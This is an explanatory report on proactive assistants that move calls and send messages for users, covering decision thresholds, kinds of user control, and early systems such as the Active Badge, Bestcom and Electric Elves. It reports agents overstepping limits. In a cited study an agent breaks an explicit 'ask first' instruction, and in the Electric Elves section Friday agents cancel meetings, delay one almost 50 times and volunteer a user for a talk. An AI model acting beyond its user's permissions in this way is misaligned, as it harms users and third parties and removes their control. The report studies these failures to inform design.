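# Assistants that reroute calls and messages on a user's behalf, and the control the user keeps

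## What these assistants do and what control over them means

An assistant is software that acts for a person through that person's devices and accounts. Most assistants wait for an instruction. Some also read the person's situation and act without being asked, for example by moving a call to another device, answering a message in another app, booking a ride or shifting a meeting. Researchers built early versions for offices in the 1990s, and by late 2026 millions of people had set one up.

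In an invented example, Ruth, an architect, is at home on a video call with a supplier at 1:35. She has to meet a client across town at 2:00, and the drive takes half an hour. Her assistant orders a car. When she picks up her phone and walks to the door, the assistant moves the call from her laptop to the phone, then to the car's speakers when she gets in. Meanwhile, it texts the client that Ruth will arrive at about 2:15. It chooses a text over an email because this client answers texts within minutes but doesn't answer emails until the next day. Ruth didn't ask for any of this that day. Months earlier she had connected her calendar, messages and ride account, and the first time the assistant offered to book a car, she tapped "always allow".

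A channel is a way for people to reach each other on a given device, so the video call on the laptop, the same call on the phone, the text and the email are all separate channels. Rerouting means moving a call or conversation from one channel to another. The assistant is proactive because it acts before Ruth has asked for that particular thing. Her "always allow" is a standing permission, which she gives once and which lets the assistant take later actions without asking again.

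Software that does all this for ordinary customers is new. OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote not long ago, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, that most agents still needed to be told what to do. Then, in September 2026, Meta launched its Muse agent. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up within a month and a half, the company reported on an October earnings call (Meta, 2026). About a quarter of them use it on any given day, and they connect it most often to shopping services, then to services such as email and calendar. *AI on your wrist?* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Muse reached the Apple Watch and Google's Wear OS watches in November. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rival Dots, which keep working while the user is away, became available to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

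### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

Ruth's assistant senses, infers, decides, acts and reports.

The assistant senses context, meaning whatever it can tell about the user's situation. In *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, a chapter for designers of phone software, Dey and Häkkilä (2008) define context broadly as any information that characterises a person, place or object relevant to the interaction. They name location as the kind systems use most. In Ruth's case, the context is a calendar entry, an open call on the laptop, the position of the phone, the traffic and a history of messages. Sensing fails when a source is missing or out of date. If the client rang that morning to move the meeting to 3:00 and Ruth didn't update her calendar, she will get a car she doesn't need and the client will be puzzled, even if every later step works perfectly.

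The assistant infers from these readings that Ruth will be late, that she wants to stay on the supplier's call, and that the client would rather have a text. The data contain none of these conclusions. Lee (2026), in the survey *Proactive Computing*, notes that a system may detect that someone is walking but not whether that person wants directions or wants to be left alone. Dey and Häkkilä add that a system usually has to combine several sources, which creates more uncertainty. Some facts never reach a sensor, such as whether Ruth was hoping for an excuse to end the supplier's call.

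Deciding is a separate step because a correct forecast does not determine what to do. Lee calls this the prediction-to-action gap. If an assistant predicts that Ruth will be late, it could order a car, offer her a button that orders one, or leave her alone. Timing also matters. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a need can emerge gradually and become something to act on only after a later change in the user's situation. In many recent systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes the decision by reading a history of the user's activity. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) objects that running the language model delays every decision about whether to activate the assistant. It proposes a model that works on a graph linking events to the people, files and other items they involve. That model predicts whether the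 current event warrants help and which of those items the help should concern.

The same arithmetic applies whatever makes the decision. Let p be the probability that Ruth wants a given action, b the benefit to her if she does, and c the harm to her if she does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, that is, when p is greater than c/(b + c). Wrongly moving a call to the phone causes about as much bother as rightly moving one saves, so the assistant should move a call whenever p is above one half. Telling a client that Ruth is late when she isn't might do nine times as much harm as a correct warning does good, and then the assistant should be more than 90% sure. Dey and Häkkilä advise designers to automate less as uncertainty about the context grows. That seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out c. A shaky guess can justify a step that Ruth can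 reverse with one tap, while a fairly good guess may not justify one that she can't reverse. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) lists irreversibility among the risks of agents that carry out plans by themselves.

An assistant that acts for the user can also fail in more ordinary ways. A call can drop as it moves between devices, or a text can go to another contact with the same first name. Actions that would each be fine alone can also go wrong in combination. For example, the assistant might tell someone that the user will arrive at 2:15, and then the driver cancels.

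Last, the assistant should report what it did. The report can be missing, late, wrong, or easy to overlook among other notifications. Dey and Häkkilä want the user to see enough of what the system is doing to recognise a malfunction, and to see more where the system is less certain. Earlier in the chapter, they cite Bellotti and Edwards's *Intelligibility and Accountability* on the need for such systems to be intelligible, so that people can find out what a system has inferred and what it is doing about it.

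The first four steps follow Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each. Their model concerns a human operator whose job includes attending to the machine. Ruth is putting on her coat and talking to a supplier, so reporting needs a step of its own. Reporting also lets her give feedback, which the assistant can use in later decisions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent builds a picture of the situation from the available context, picks an action, and then adds the action and whatever it observes next, including the user's feedback, to the context for the next round. If Ruth never learns about the text, she gives no feedback on it, and an assistant could easily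 mistake her silence for approval.

### Rules, commands and proactive action

Plain call forwarding already does some of what Ruth's assistant does. She sets her office phone to forward calls to her mobile after four unanswered rings. She chooses both the condition and the action, and the phone only checks whether the condition holds. Rules can also use more context than a count of rings. Lee mentions phones that silence notifications during a meeting, and notes that many context-aware systems are still rule-based. A rule misfires when its author didn't foresee a case, but the author can usually work out what happened, and can rewrite the rule.

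When users give a command, they decide at that moment what the assistant should do. If Ruth says "text the client that I'm running late", the assistant may choose the wording, and perhaps the number to send it to, but it sends the text because she wanted it sent then. An instruction is still a command even if it starts a long and complicated job.

When an assistant acts proactively, it decides when to act as well as carrying out the action. Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. Ruth's standing permission, "always allow", makes this harder to see because it looks like a rule she wrote. She can work out from her forwarding rule which calls will move, but with "always allow" she knows only that the assistant may order cars, and has to wait to see when it decides she needs one.

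Researchers use the word "proactive" loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that it covers both simple reminders and systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. One useful distinction is how far the assistant goes before a person steps in. Oh and colleagues separate preparing (gathering material without showing it), suggesting (presenting something for review) and executing (acting without further confirmation). An assistant that looks up car prices in the background is preparing, one that shows the user an offer is suggesting, and one that orders the car is executing. Lee's five-level scale ends with machines that act in the physical world, such as robots.

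Ruth still makes the decision after a reminder, so most of the dispute about control concerns execution. But preparation also raises the issue of control, because the assistant had to go through Ruth's messages to learn that the client prefers texts.

### Four kinds of control

Ruth can have control over what her assistant does in four ways: she can decide whether something happens, decide how it happens (by which channel, in what words, at what price), know that it happened, and undo it. Someone who complains of having lost control to an assistant may mean the loss of any of these. The control Ruth has in each of these ways differs among her assistant's four actions.

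| What the assistant does | Does Ruth decide whether? | Does she decide how? | Does she know? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the call to her phone | No | No | At once, since the phone is in her hand | Yes, with a tap |
| Moves the call to the car's speakers | No | No | At once | She can move the call back, but the driver has heard part of it |
| Orders the car | Only in advance, through "always allow" | No | If she sees the notification | Free of charge at first, then for a fee |
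| Texts the client | No | No | Only if the assistant tells her | No, she can only send a correction |

A small design change can alter which decisions the user controls. Suppose the assistant first shows Ruth an approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse one action before it happens, that reads "Let the client know you're late?" Ruth now decides whether the client hears from her, but not how, because the prompt shows neither the channel nor the message. If it showed the finished text and the client's number, she would control both whether and how the client hears from her. A command such as "sort out the client for me" also leaves the channel and wording to the assistant, so a user can lose control of them even if the assistant never acts unasked.

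The kinds of control also depend on one another. Ruth can't undo an action she doesn't know about, and finding out too late is often as bad as not knowing. If the ride company lets her cancel free of charge for five minutes and she reads the notification after ten, she has to pay a fee to cancel. Lee recommends reversible actions, safe fallback states and an explicit override, mainly for robots and smart buildings. Text messages need the same care, because the sender can't reliably take one back once the other person has read it.

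Oh and colleagues tested something close to how much it matters to people when an assistant makes a decision for them, but they still know about it and can undo it. They gave 30 students and professionals, all familiar with AI agents, written scenarios that included week-long logs of an agent at work. In one, a user taking a language class has told the agent always to get confirmation before it adds a review session or reminder to the calendar. On day 2 the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, and then tells the user. The session is sensible and clashes with nothing, the agent reports honestly what it did, and a calendar entry is easy to delete.

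Participants' trust fell anyway. Across the logs, average trust dropped by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by 1.27 when it went the other way. Where the agent overstepped once and then went back to asking, trust ended at 3.43, a full point below its starting level, although participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. So an honest report and an easy undo did not make up for taking the decision away from the user, at least for participants reading about somebody else's calendar. But the agent in the scenario had broken an explicit instruction. One participant said, "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". Ruth gave no such instruction, and by choosing "always allow" she arguably invited the car. The study is good evidence that people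 resent an assistant that ignores a stated limit, but weaker evidence about how they react to unasked action when nobody has stated one.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask the user more often, but this means more interruptions. Dey and Häkkilä recommend confirmation dialogues to keep the user in control, then warn against unnecessary interruptions in their next guideline, and they acknowledge that the two conflict. Researchers also lack good instruments for finding the balance. Zargham and colleagues observe that the standard questionnaires, such as the System Usability Scale, have been validated only for systems that respond to requests, and that evaluations often overlook whether users feel they control and consent to what a system does unasked.

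The assistant's actions also affect Ruth's counterparts, the client who receives the text and the supplier on the call, and neither of them ever tapped "always allow". The client may believe that Ruth wrote the text herself. The client may also have given her that number for emergencies, or may reply with something private that software will read before Ruth does. The supplier was quoting prices to one person in a quiet room, and now a driver can hear them too. Dey and Häkkilä ask designers to consider the social effect of an action before a system takes it, partly because the system's behaviour reflects on its user. If the text is curt, the client will think Ruth is curt. But her settings don't protect the counterparts' own interests. Even if Ruth had approved the move to the car's speakers, the supplier would have had no say in it.

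## Office calls that follow the person: the Active Badge and Microsoft's call routing

An office phone rings on its desk whether or not its owner is in the room. Researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s tried two ways of choosing a better place to send the call. One was to route by location, ringing the phone nearest to the person. The other was to route by expected benefit, estimating how valuable the call would be to the person at that moment and how much the interruption would disrupt them. A system that routes by expected benefit may send a call to voicemail even though the person is sitting next to a phone.

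### Routing by location

In February 1990 Olivetti Research, a laboratory of 32 people in Cambridge, England, installed a system that tracked its staff around the building so that phone calls could reach them. *The Active Badge Location System* (Want, Hopper and colleagues, 1992) describes the badge that people clipped to a shirt or belt, a square 55 millimetres across weighing 40 grams. Every 15 seconds the badge sent out its own code in infrared light for a tenth of a second, and sensors on the walls and ceilings picked it up. Infrared reflects around a small room but does not pass through walls, so each signal showed which room the badge was in. The badge had no off switch, because the designers expected people to forget to turn it back on. It shut itself down in the dark, so leaving it in a drawer overnight saved the battery.

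The receptionist's screen listed each person's name, the nearest phone extension, a description of the place, and a percentage for how likely the person was to be there. A figure below 100% meant the person was moving about. If no sensor had detected a badge for five minutes, the screen showed the last place and time instead. When a call came in, the receptionist looked up the name and forwarded the call by hand.

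The badge automated the sensing and some of the inferring, and a person did the rest. Want, Hopper and colleagues state in the laboratory's technical report of the same title that the demonstration system did not route calls automatically. They built an interface that let certain switchboards forward calls by themselves, but it remained a proof of concept. Switchboard makers kept their designs proprietary, British rules on connecting computers to the phone network were strict, and the researchers could not interest a telecommunications company in changing the software.

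Management asked everyone to wear a badge for two weeks, then made it optional. Over the first ten working days, far fewer calls failed to reach the right person, and the main laboratory no longer got constant enquiries about where people were. After a month the receptionist found it hard to work without the screen, and people kept wearing their badges. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the inventors were reporting on their own colleagues, most of them engineers, and gave no counts of calls before and after.

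The staff liked having calls routed to them, but they wanted more control over when. The paper's examples are someone who has just been called into the boss's office, someone in the lunch room between 12 and 1, and a group that has started an unplanned meeting in a conference room. In each case the system has the right location, but the call is still unwelcome. A receptionist who sees on the screen that a colleague is in the director's office can offer to take a message, whereas an automatic switchboard would put the call through unless somebody had written a rule against it.

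Want and colleagues suggested letting people set conditions based on where they were, who was with them and what time it was. They also proposed a badge with a button. Pressing it in a meeting room would stop calls to that room until a sensor detected the badge somewhere else. This is a clever design because people who silence a phone for a meeting often forget to turn the sound back on. Later badges did have a small microprocessor and two-way communication, according to the University of Cambridge, whose computer laboratory also used the system.

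To send calls to people wherever they were, the Olivetti system had to track them all day, even when nobody was calling. It kept no permanent record, but anyone with access could look up who was near a colleague or where that colleague had been over the past hour. The researchers acknowledged that most people's first reaction to such a system is horror. Their main reassurance was that it tracked badges, not people, so anyone who didn't want to be found could leave the badge on a desk. This gave wearers real control, but their calls would then ring at an empty desk and the receptionist would give callers false information. The researchers proposed a better remedy, which was to let wearers choose who could locate them and see who had looked and how often, but they did not report building it. By the time of the 1992 paper, the system covered four sites with more than 100 badges, and the researchers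 thought the important question was no longer technical but "Do we want to be part of a location system?"

### The same idea in phones and homes

A mobile phone usually moves with its owner, but the Olivetti problem returns when the owner leaves it at home. *On-device assistant to provide access to device functionality without physical access* (Cărbune and Feuz, 2019) proposes an assistant for that case. When the user logs in to a work computer, the assistant compares the computer's location with the phone's. If the two are apart, it forwards incoming calls to the work phone, and text messages and important notifications to a chat app on the work computer. For example, if a friend, Jane, sends a message to the phone asking whether the user is free for coffee, the user can read it and reply in the work chat app, and the assistant sends the reply to Jane through the app she used.

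The user gives permission for all this in advance and can turn it off. Jane has no such choice, and the design includes no way to let her know that her message has gone to a workplace screen. If the user does not pick up a forwarded call, the assistant can answer it, explain that the user is away from the phone, and give the caller the work number. This is helpful when the caller is a relative, but a stranger would also learn that the owner is away from the phone and get their work number.

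*Media and Communications in a Connected Environment* (2018), a US patent application, describes moving a call between devices while it is in progress. In one example, a man comes home talking on his mobile phone. An assistant device in the house detects the call, through a link to the phone or through its own microphone and camera, and transfers it over the home network to the television and speakers. The voice call may become a video call. If he walks into another room, the picture and sound move with him.

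This design uses much more context than the badge did. If the camera or microphone picks up other people in the room, the assistant can leave the call on the phone because the man may want privacy. It can also look up who is on the other end, and offer video with family and friends but only sound with strangers and co-workers. These are sensible guesses about what the man would want, but they may not suit the other person, who may be in pyjamas, or may be telling him something in confidence while the man's teenage son listens from the stairs, out of the camera's view. The device also has to listen to a conversation to decide whether to move it, and one of the claims has the device analyse what the speakers are saying.

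Both documents are proposals, and neither is evidence that anyone has sold such a product or that it would work. Cărbune and Feuz wrote a defensive publication, which puts an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it. The other document is a patent application, which is a request for exclusive rights to an idea that its owner may never build.

Google's Pixel phones now offer a more modest feature, Take a Message, which steps in only after the user has missed or declined a call, so the user still decides whether to answer. The phone plays the caller a greeting and a disclosure, records the message, and shows the user a recording and a transcript. According to Google's *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private*, both stay on the phone unless the user chooses to share them, and the recording stops if the user joins the call. The feature works in Australia, Ireland, the UK and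 the US. It can flag likely spam from numbers outside the user's contacts, and the user can turn it off in the settings. It may soon take somewhat more account of context. In *Google's working on a Pixel upgrade for handling calls on your commute*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) report unreleased work on special Take a Message notifications for Transit mode, which adjusts a phone's settings to reduce disturbance on the way to work.

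Google has gone further with outgoing calls. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a tool that calls a business, works through the automated menus, waits on hold and speaks for the user. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. Google released it in September 2026 as an early preview for paying subscribers in the US with a Pixel 11. By the usual distinction this is a command, because the user has to start each call, even if the software then handles much of it alone.

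A Google patent filing would bring the same sort of conversation to incoming calls. In *Google Is Creating a Chatbot That Will Take Calls on Your Behalf*, March (2025) describes a chatbot that answers calls, deals with routine questions, and consults the user only about important decisions. If a company rings about a damaged parcel, for example, the user might see two buttons, "re-order" and "refund". The arrangement depends on how the software separates choices it should put to the user from those it can make alone, and knowing the user's location doesn't help with that.

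### When to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described in general terms how software and its user could share a task, with either able to take the next step. His example was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email and calendar program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to check.

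Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the user wants and what the software does, and chose the option with the highest expected value. A simplified version adds the bother of reading and answering a question, c, to the earlier sum about when Ruth's assistant should act. The harm of an unwanted action, previously c, is now k. As before, p is the probability that the user wants the action, and b is the benefit if they do. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

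Acting is worth pb − (1 − p)k on average, so, as before, it beats doing nothing when

p > k/(b + k).

Now suppose the system can ask, and that the user always answers correctly. The action then happens only if the user wants it, and the system pays c either way, so asking is worth pb − c. This beats doing nothing when

p > c/b.

To compare acting with asking, set pb − (1 − p)k against pb − c. The term pb appears on both sides and drops out. Acting is better when (1 − p)k is less than c, or

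p > 1 − c/k.

In other words, a question is worth its cost as long as it is cheaper than the expected harm of going ahead without one.

Suppose Ruth, the architect with the eager assistant, is meeting a client when a supplier rings her office line. The assistant could forward the call so that her mobile rings out loud, which has a value to her of 2 if she wants the call and −8 if she doesn't. If the assistant can't ask her, it should forward the call only when p, the probability that she wants it, is above 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8. But suppose it can ask by making the phone buzz silently and show the supplier's name with two buttons, and this interruption has a value of −0.5. Then it should do nothing when p is below 0.5/2 = 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.9375, and forward the call without asking only when p is above 0.9375.

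| Probability that Ruth wants the call | Value of forwarding it | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −6.0 | −0.1 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −3.0 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Forward |

At 0.85, an assistant that can't ask Ruth would forward the call and be right most of the time. A silent buzz is still better because it disturbs her little and removes a 15% chance of a loud interruption. An unobtrusive way of asking therefore lets Ruth make some decisions that the assistant would otherwise have made for her, and take calls in the middle range that she would otherwise have missed.

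As asking becomes more disruptive, the range in which the assistant asks shrinks from both ends, and with these figures it vanishes when c reaches 1.6. If Ruth is giving a presentation from the phone itself, so that any question would appear in front of the client, the assistant goes back to forwarding every call above 0.8. The rule therefore lets the software act without her more readily when she is harder to interrupt. But Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is deep in another task. If k rises from 8 to 18 during the presentation, the threshold for acting without asking rises to 0.9.

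The result also depends heavily on the assumption that users answer correctly. People with approval fatigue accept prompts without reading them. If Ruth taps "yes" to one in ten of the calls she doesn't want, asking beats doing nothing only when p is above about 0.46, nearly double the earlier figure. She may also not answer at all. The designers of Electric Elves, a research project whose agents moved their users' meetings, had to deal with this problem.

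LookOut had several features that made its guesses less risky. When it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with a long email than with a short one, since Horvitz had measured how long people read before they wanted the calendar. If the user ignored a question, the question disappeared. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. They could also keep LookOut in manual mode, where it could show a red check mark whenever it *would* have acted, so they could assess its judgement before letting it act on its own. An assistant that asks for "always allow" permission on its first day gives the user no comparable way to assess it.

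### Estimating what an interruption costs

The rule needs numbers, and how much an interruption disrupts someone changes from minute to minute. Horvitz's group spent several years trying to estimate this. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, which decided whether, when and on which device to alert someone about emails, instant messages, news and stock prices. Its inputs included the user's calendar, activity on each device, a microphone that listened for conversation, and a camera that tracked whether the user's head was turned towards the screen. A statistical model combined these into probabilities for about 15 states of attention, such as "high-focus solo activity" and "conversation in office".

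The system then scored every style of alert on every device, from a small silent picture to a large display with a loud sound. It took the value of seeing the message now instead of later, reduced it for any information a small screen would lose and for the chance that the user would miss the alert, and subtracted a penalty for the disruption. It chose the alert with the highest score, or held the message if every score was negative. In one example from the article, only two items, both instant messages, were worth passing on at once. The group was also working on a compromise called bounded deferral, in which a device waits for a good moment to deliver a message, but delivers it by a deadline at the latest.

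Bestcom applied the same reasoning to phone calls. *Considering Costs of Interruption and Deferral in Routing Interpersonal Communications* describes an experimental version, Bestcom-X, which Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues connected to the switchboard at Microsoft's headquarters. Users first had to train it by marking meetings on their calendars as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption, and by labelling moments in video recordings of themselves at work when a call would have been more or less disruptive. They also stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid a call at each level. The system could then estimate the cost of interrupting them at any time by weighting each dollar figure by the probability of that level.

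Suppose that a call would cost a user $1 at the low level, $5 at the medium level and $20 at the high level, and that the system puts the probabilities at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected cost is $0.60 + $1.50 + $2.00, or $4.10. The system compares this with the amount the user would pay to take the call now rather than later, which users set for groups of people. In the paper's example, people whom the user is due to meet later that day get $10. Since that is more than $4.10, their calls go through to whichever phone the user has named as best for that time and place. A caller from a $3 group gets voicemail or, if the user has allowed it, an offer to reschedule. To reschedule, the system looks for times when an interruption will cost less and asks the caller, rather than the user, to pick one.

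In the group's experiments, the models categorized meetings correctly 81% of the time and moments at the office computer 73% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but about a quarter of the judgements about people at their desks were wrong. Only six people tested Bestcom-X, and the researchers concluded that the training was too much work for typical users.

They therefore built a simpler version, Bestcom-ET, which let people state their preferences directly. At first it followed plain rules, such as forwarding calls to a mobile phone when the office computer was locked, and 933 employees used it. In September 2003 the team added a rough cost-benefit mode. Users rated the priority of callers and the cost of interruption in various situations as low, medium or high, for instance "high" while showing slides. A call got through if the caller's priority was at least as high as the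 current cost. Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues report in *Experiences with the Design, Fielding, and Evaluation of a Real-Time Communications Agent* that most people needed 5 to 15 minutes for each part of the set-up.

The cost-benefit mode had handled 2,236 calls by the time the team wrote up its results. It put 1,705 through and sent 531 to voicemail. Of those 531, 351 came from medium-priority callers at times the user had defined as high-cost. The figures show that the system intervened often and followed its settings, but not how many of the 531 calls the users would have wanted to take. The users were also volunteers who liked trying new software, and nobody surveyed their callers.

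The 87 people who completed both surveys rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I would like clear summaries of what will happen when different people call" received the highest average, 4.51. The existing controls scored 3.87, and a system that learned users' preferences by watching them scored 3.62. So these users were fairly content with the amount of control they had, and mainly wanted to understand what they had set up. One complained that they couldn't tell what would change if a colleague went from medium to high priority.

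The team responded with a display called "What will happen now?", which listed the people who could get through at that moment and what would happen to everyone else. It also added a log that explained each call. For example, an entry might show that a caller with medium priority had to wait until 3:00 because the user was in conversation and had required high priority for interruptions at such times. The user could then change the responsible setting from the log. This was possible because Bestcom-ET used settings that users had written themselves. Explaining a decision by Bestcom-X would have meant describing a network of probabilities learned from labelled video. In *Bayesphone*, Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005) returned to learned models for mobile phones, with decisions computed in advance because phones of the time were too weak to compute them on the spot.

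### What the rule leaves out

Horvitz's rule gives the best action for a given set of costs, but it does not specify who should set them. In LookOut, the designers chose default values that users could change. In Bestcom, the person receiving the call set them, but the Bestcom-X paper mentions that an employer could supply its own goals instead. If Ruth's firm assigned a ringing phone in a client meeting a cost of 2 instead of 8, the threshold for forwarding a call without asking would fall from 0.9375 to 0.75. Her phone would ring in far more meetings, even though the assistant's predictions were just as good as before. She could not tell from the ringing whether the assistant had misjudged her or had correctly applied the firm's priorities.

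The system considers the caller's interests only as far as the user cares about them. Horvitz and colleagues considered weighing the caller and the recipient equally, but favoured the recipient because the caller is the one who wants something, usually without having arranged the call. They also kept the reasons for each decision confidential by default, so a caller who reached voicemail would not learn that the user had ranked the call below their current work. For incoming calls this seems fair, because people have always been free not to pick up and don't owe every caller an explanation.

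But if the assistant texts Ruth's client unasked, the client becomes the one whose attention is sought without prior arrangement. By the reasoning behind Bestcom, the client's preferences should then decide whether, when and through which channel the text is sent. An assistant that weighs only the benefits and drawbacks for Ruth has no way to take those preferences into account.

The rule also assumes that someone finds out about mistakes. Users notice when a phone rings at the wrong moment and can then change the settings, but they don't hear a call that wrongly goes to voicemail. LookOut updated its model based on what users did after reading a message. If they opened the calendar soon afterwards, it stored the message as relevant to scheduling. That was reasonable for email, since users could see the message and open the calendar by hand. But people can't show that they wanted a call if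 they don't know that anyone rang. If an assistant learned from complaints alone, users would report nearly all the calls it should have blocked and few of those it should have put through, so it would gradually block too many.

Phones can fail to alert their owners to calls even when no assistant is involved. *Pixel not receiving calls?* (Diaz, 2026) reported in July 2026 that owners of Google's Pixel phones were getting no alert when people called them, and that Google's own Phone app was the suspected cause. To the owner, such a fault looks the same as receiving no calls, or as an assistant misjudging which calls are welcome. Bestcom-X emailed its users an account of what it had done with each call, so users who read it could have spotted a wrong decision, but the account could not have included calls that never reached the system.

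## Electric Elves: agents that moved their users' meetings

In June 2000, each member of a research group at the University of Southern California began using an assistant that could reschedule meetings. If a user ignored LookOut's question about an appointment, the question disappeared and nobody else was affected, but ignoring one of these assistants did affect other people. When it asked its user "are you coming?" and got no reply, the other attendees might already be sitting in the meeting room.

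The researchers named the project Electric Elves and called each personal assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents running day and night. Nine acted for one person each, and the others did shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports ten users between June and December 2000. Friday located its user from the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII wireless handheld organiser. It could reach the user through a box on the computer screen, the Palm, a mobile phone or a spoken message.

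If the user was too far away to arrive on time, Friday asked whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others go ahead, and then informed the other attendees' assistants. If the user didn't reply, Friday could decide by itself. For example, USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how Milind Tambe, who led the group, got stuck in traffic on a trip to the airport to pick up a visitor. His Friday detected from GPS data that he would miss a meeting and had it postponed without Tambe doing anything.

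The assistants also ordered lunch by fax, so often that the owner of a local Subway remarked that he might have to start marketing to computers. They found speakers for the group's research meetings by auction. Friday could bid for its user, indicating whether the user was able and willing to present. Software settled six of the eight auctions between July and November. A researcher won the 27 July auction with a bid that marked him as willing but not able to present.

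Chalupsky and colleagues report that the assistants monitored 1,128 meetings and automatically rescheduled 230 of them, while people rescheduled another 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues give a lower total of nearly 700 meetings in seven months, and neither paper explains the difference. In both accounts, the software made many of the changes on its own, but users also often stepped in.

### Learning when to act alone

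Friday needed adjustable autonomy, a design in which the system decides case by case whether to act itself or hand the decision to a person. The user usually had better information than Friday about whether they would make a meeting, but couldn't answer questions all day.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, used these records to build two decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a prediction. One tree predicted which action the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked. If the second tree indicated that Friday could act alone, Friday took the action the first tree predicted.

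Early tests went well, but when Friday had learned to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time because Friday had nothing to tell them. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree predicted. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, Scerri and colleagues recorded what they call "dramatic failures":

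- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
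- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again generalised too far, and acted when he didn't answer in time.

A learner can be right most of the time and still make a serious mistake. Suppose Ruth is out of the office shortly before ten meetings and tells her assistant to cancel eight of them, all informal chats with colleagues. A decision tree that predicts her most likely answer will learn to cancel when she is out, and will match her choices 80% of the time. Unless it also learns to consider who the meeting is with, it will cancel on an important client too. Its accuracy score counts that as one error, the same as wrongly cancelling an informal chat. Even an assistant that was right 99% of the time would make about 11 mistakes in 1,128 meetings, and the harm would depend on which meetings were affected.

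When users said that Friday could make "such decisions" alone, they gave it standing permission without defining the limits, which the software then had to infer. Tambe may have been happy for Friday to cancel some meetings, but he had never agreed to let it cancel one with the director.

The five-minute limit made matters worse by giving Friday the decisions it was least fit to make. The limit applied only after Friday had asked the user, and Friday asked only when it had learned that the user should decide. Five minutes was also far too short for some questions. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a question on the user's computer, an hour for one sent to a Palm, and about two days for a request to give a talk. If an answer is equally likely to come at any moment, as their model assumes, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% at the computer,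 8% on the Palm and about 0.2% for the talk.

### Planning for silence

The researchers concluded that Friday needed to consider how much harm a mistake would do, and that it needed more choices than asking the user or acting on its own. If a meeting is about to start and the user hasn't answered, Friday can delay it by 15 minutes. The delay inconveniences people, but much less than a wrong cancellation would, and it gives the user more time to respond.

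They called the new approach a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that either give someone control of the decision or change the arrangements to buy time. In their notation, H means the human controls the decision, A means the agent does, and D means the agent changes the arrangements, here by delaying the meeting. The first version of Friday used H, which asks the user and waits indefinitely, and then H(5)A, which asks and acts after five minutes without an answer. A longer strategy, HDHA, asks the user, delays the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time to decide, and only then acts.

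To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues estimate how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user is likely to answer, what it costs to keep the others waiting, and what a delay costs and gains. For a strategy that asks and then acts after T minutes, the average value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t)[h − W(t)] dt + S(T)[a − W(T)].

Here h is the average value of the user's decision, and a is the average value of Friday's own decision. W(t) is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting t minutes, p(t) describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and S(T) is the probability that the user has not answered by time T. The integral covers the cases in which the user answers by then, and the other term covers the cases in which the user does not.

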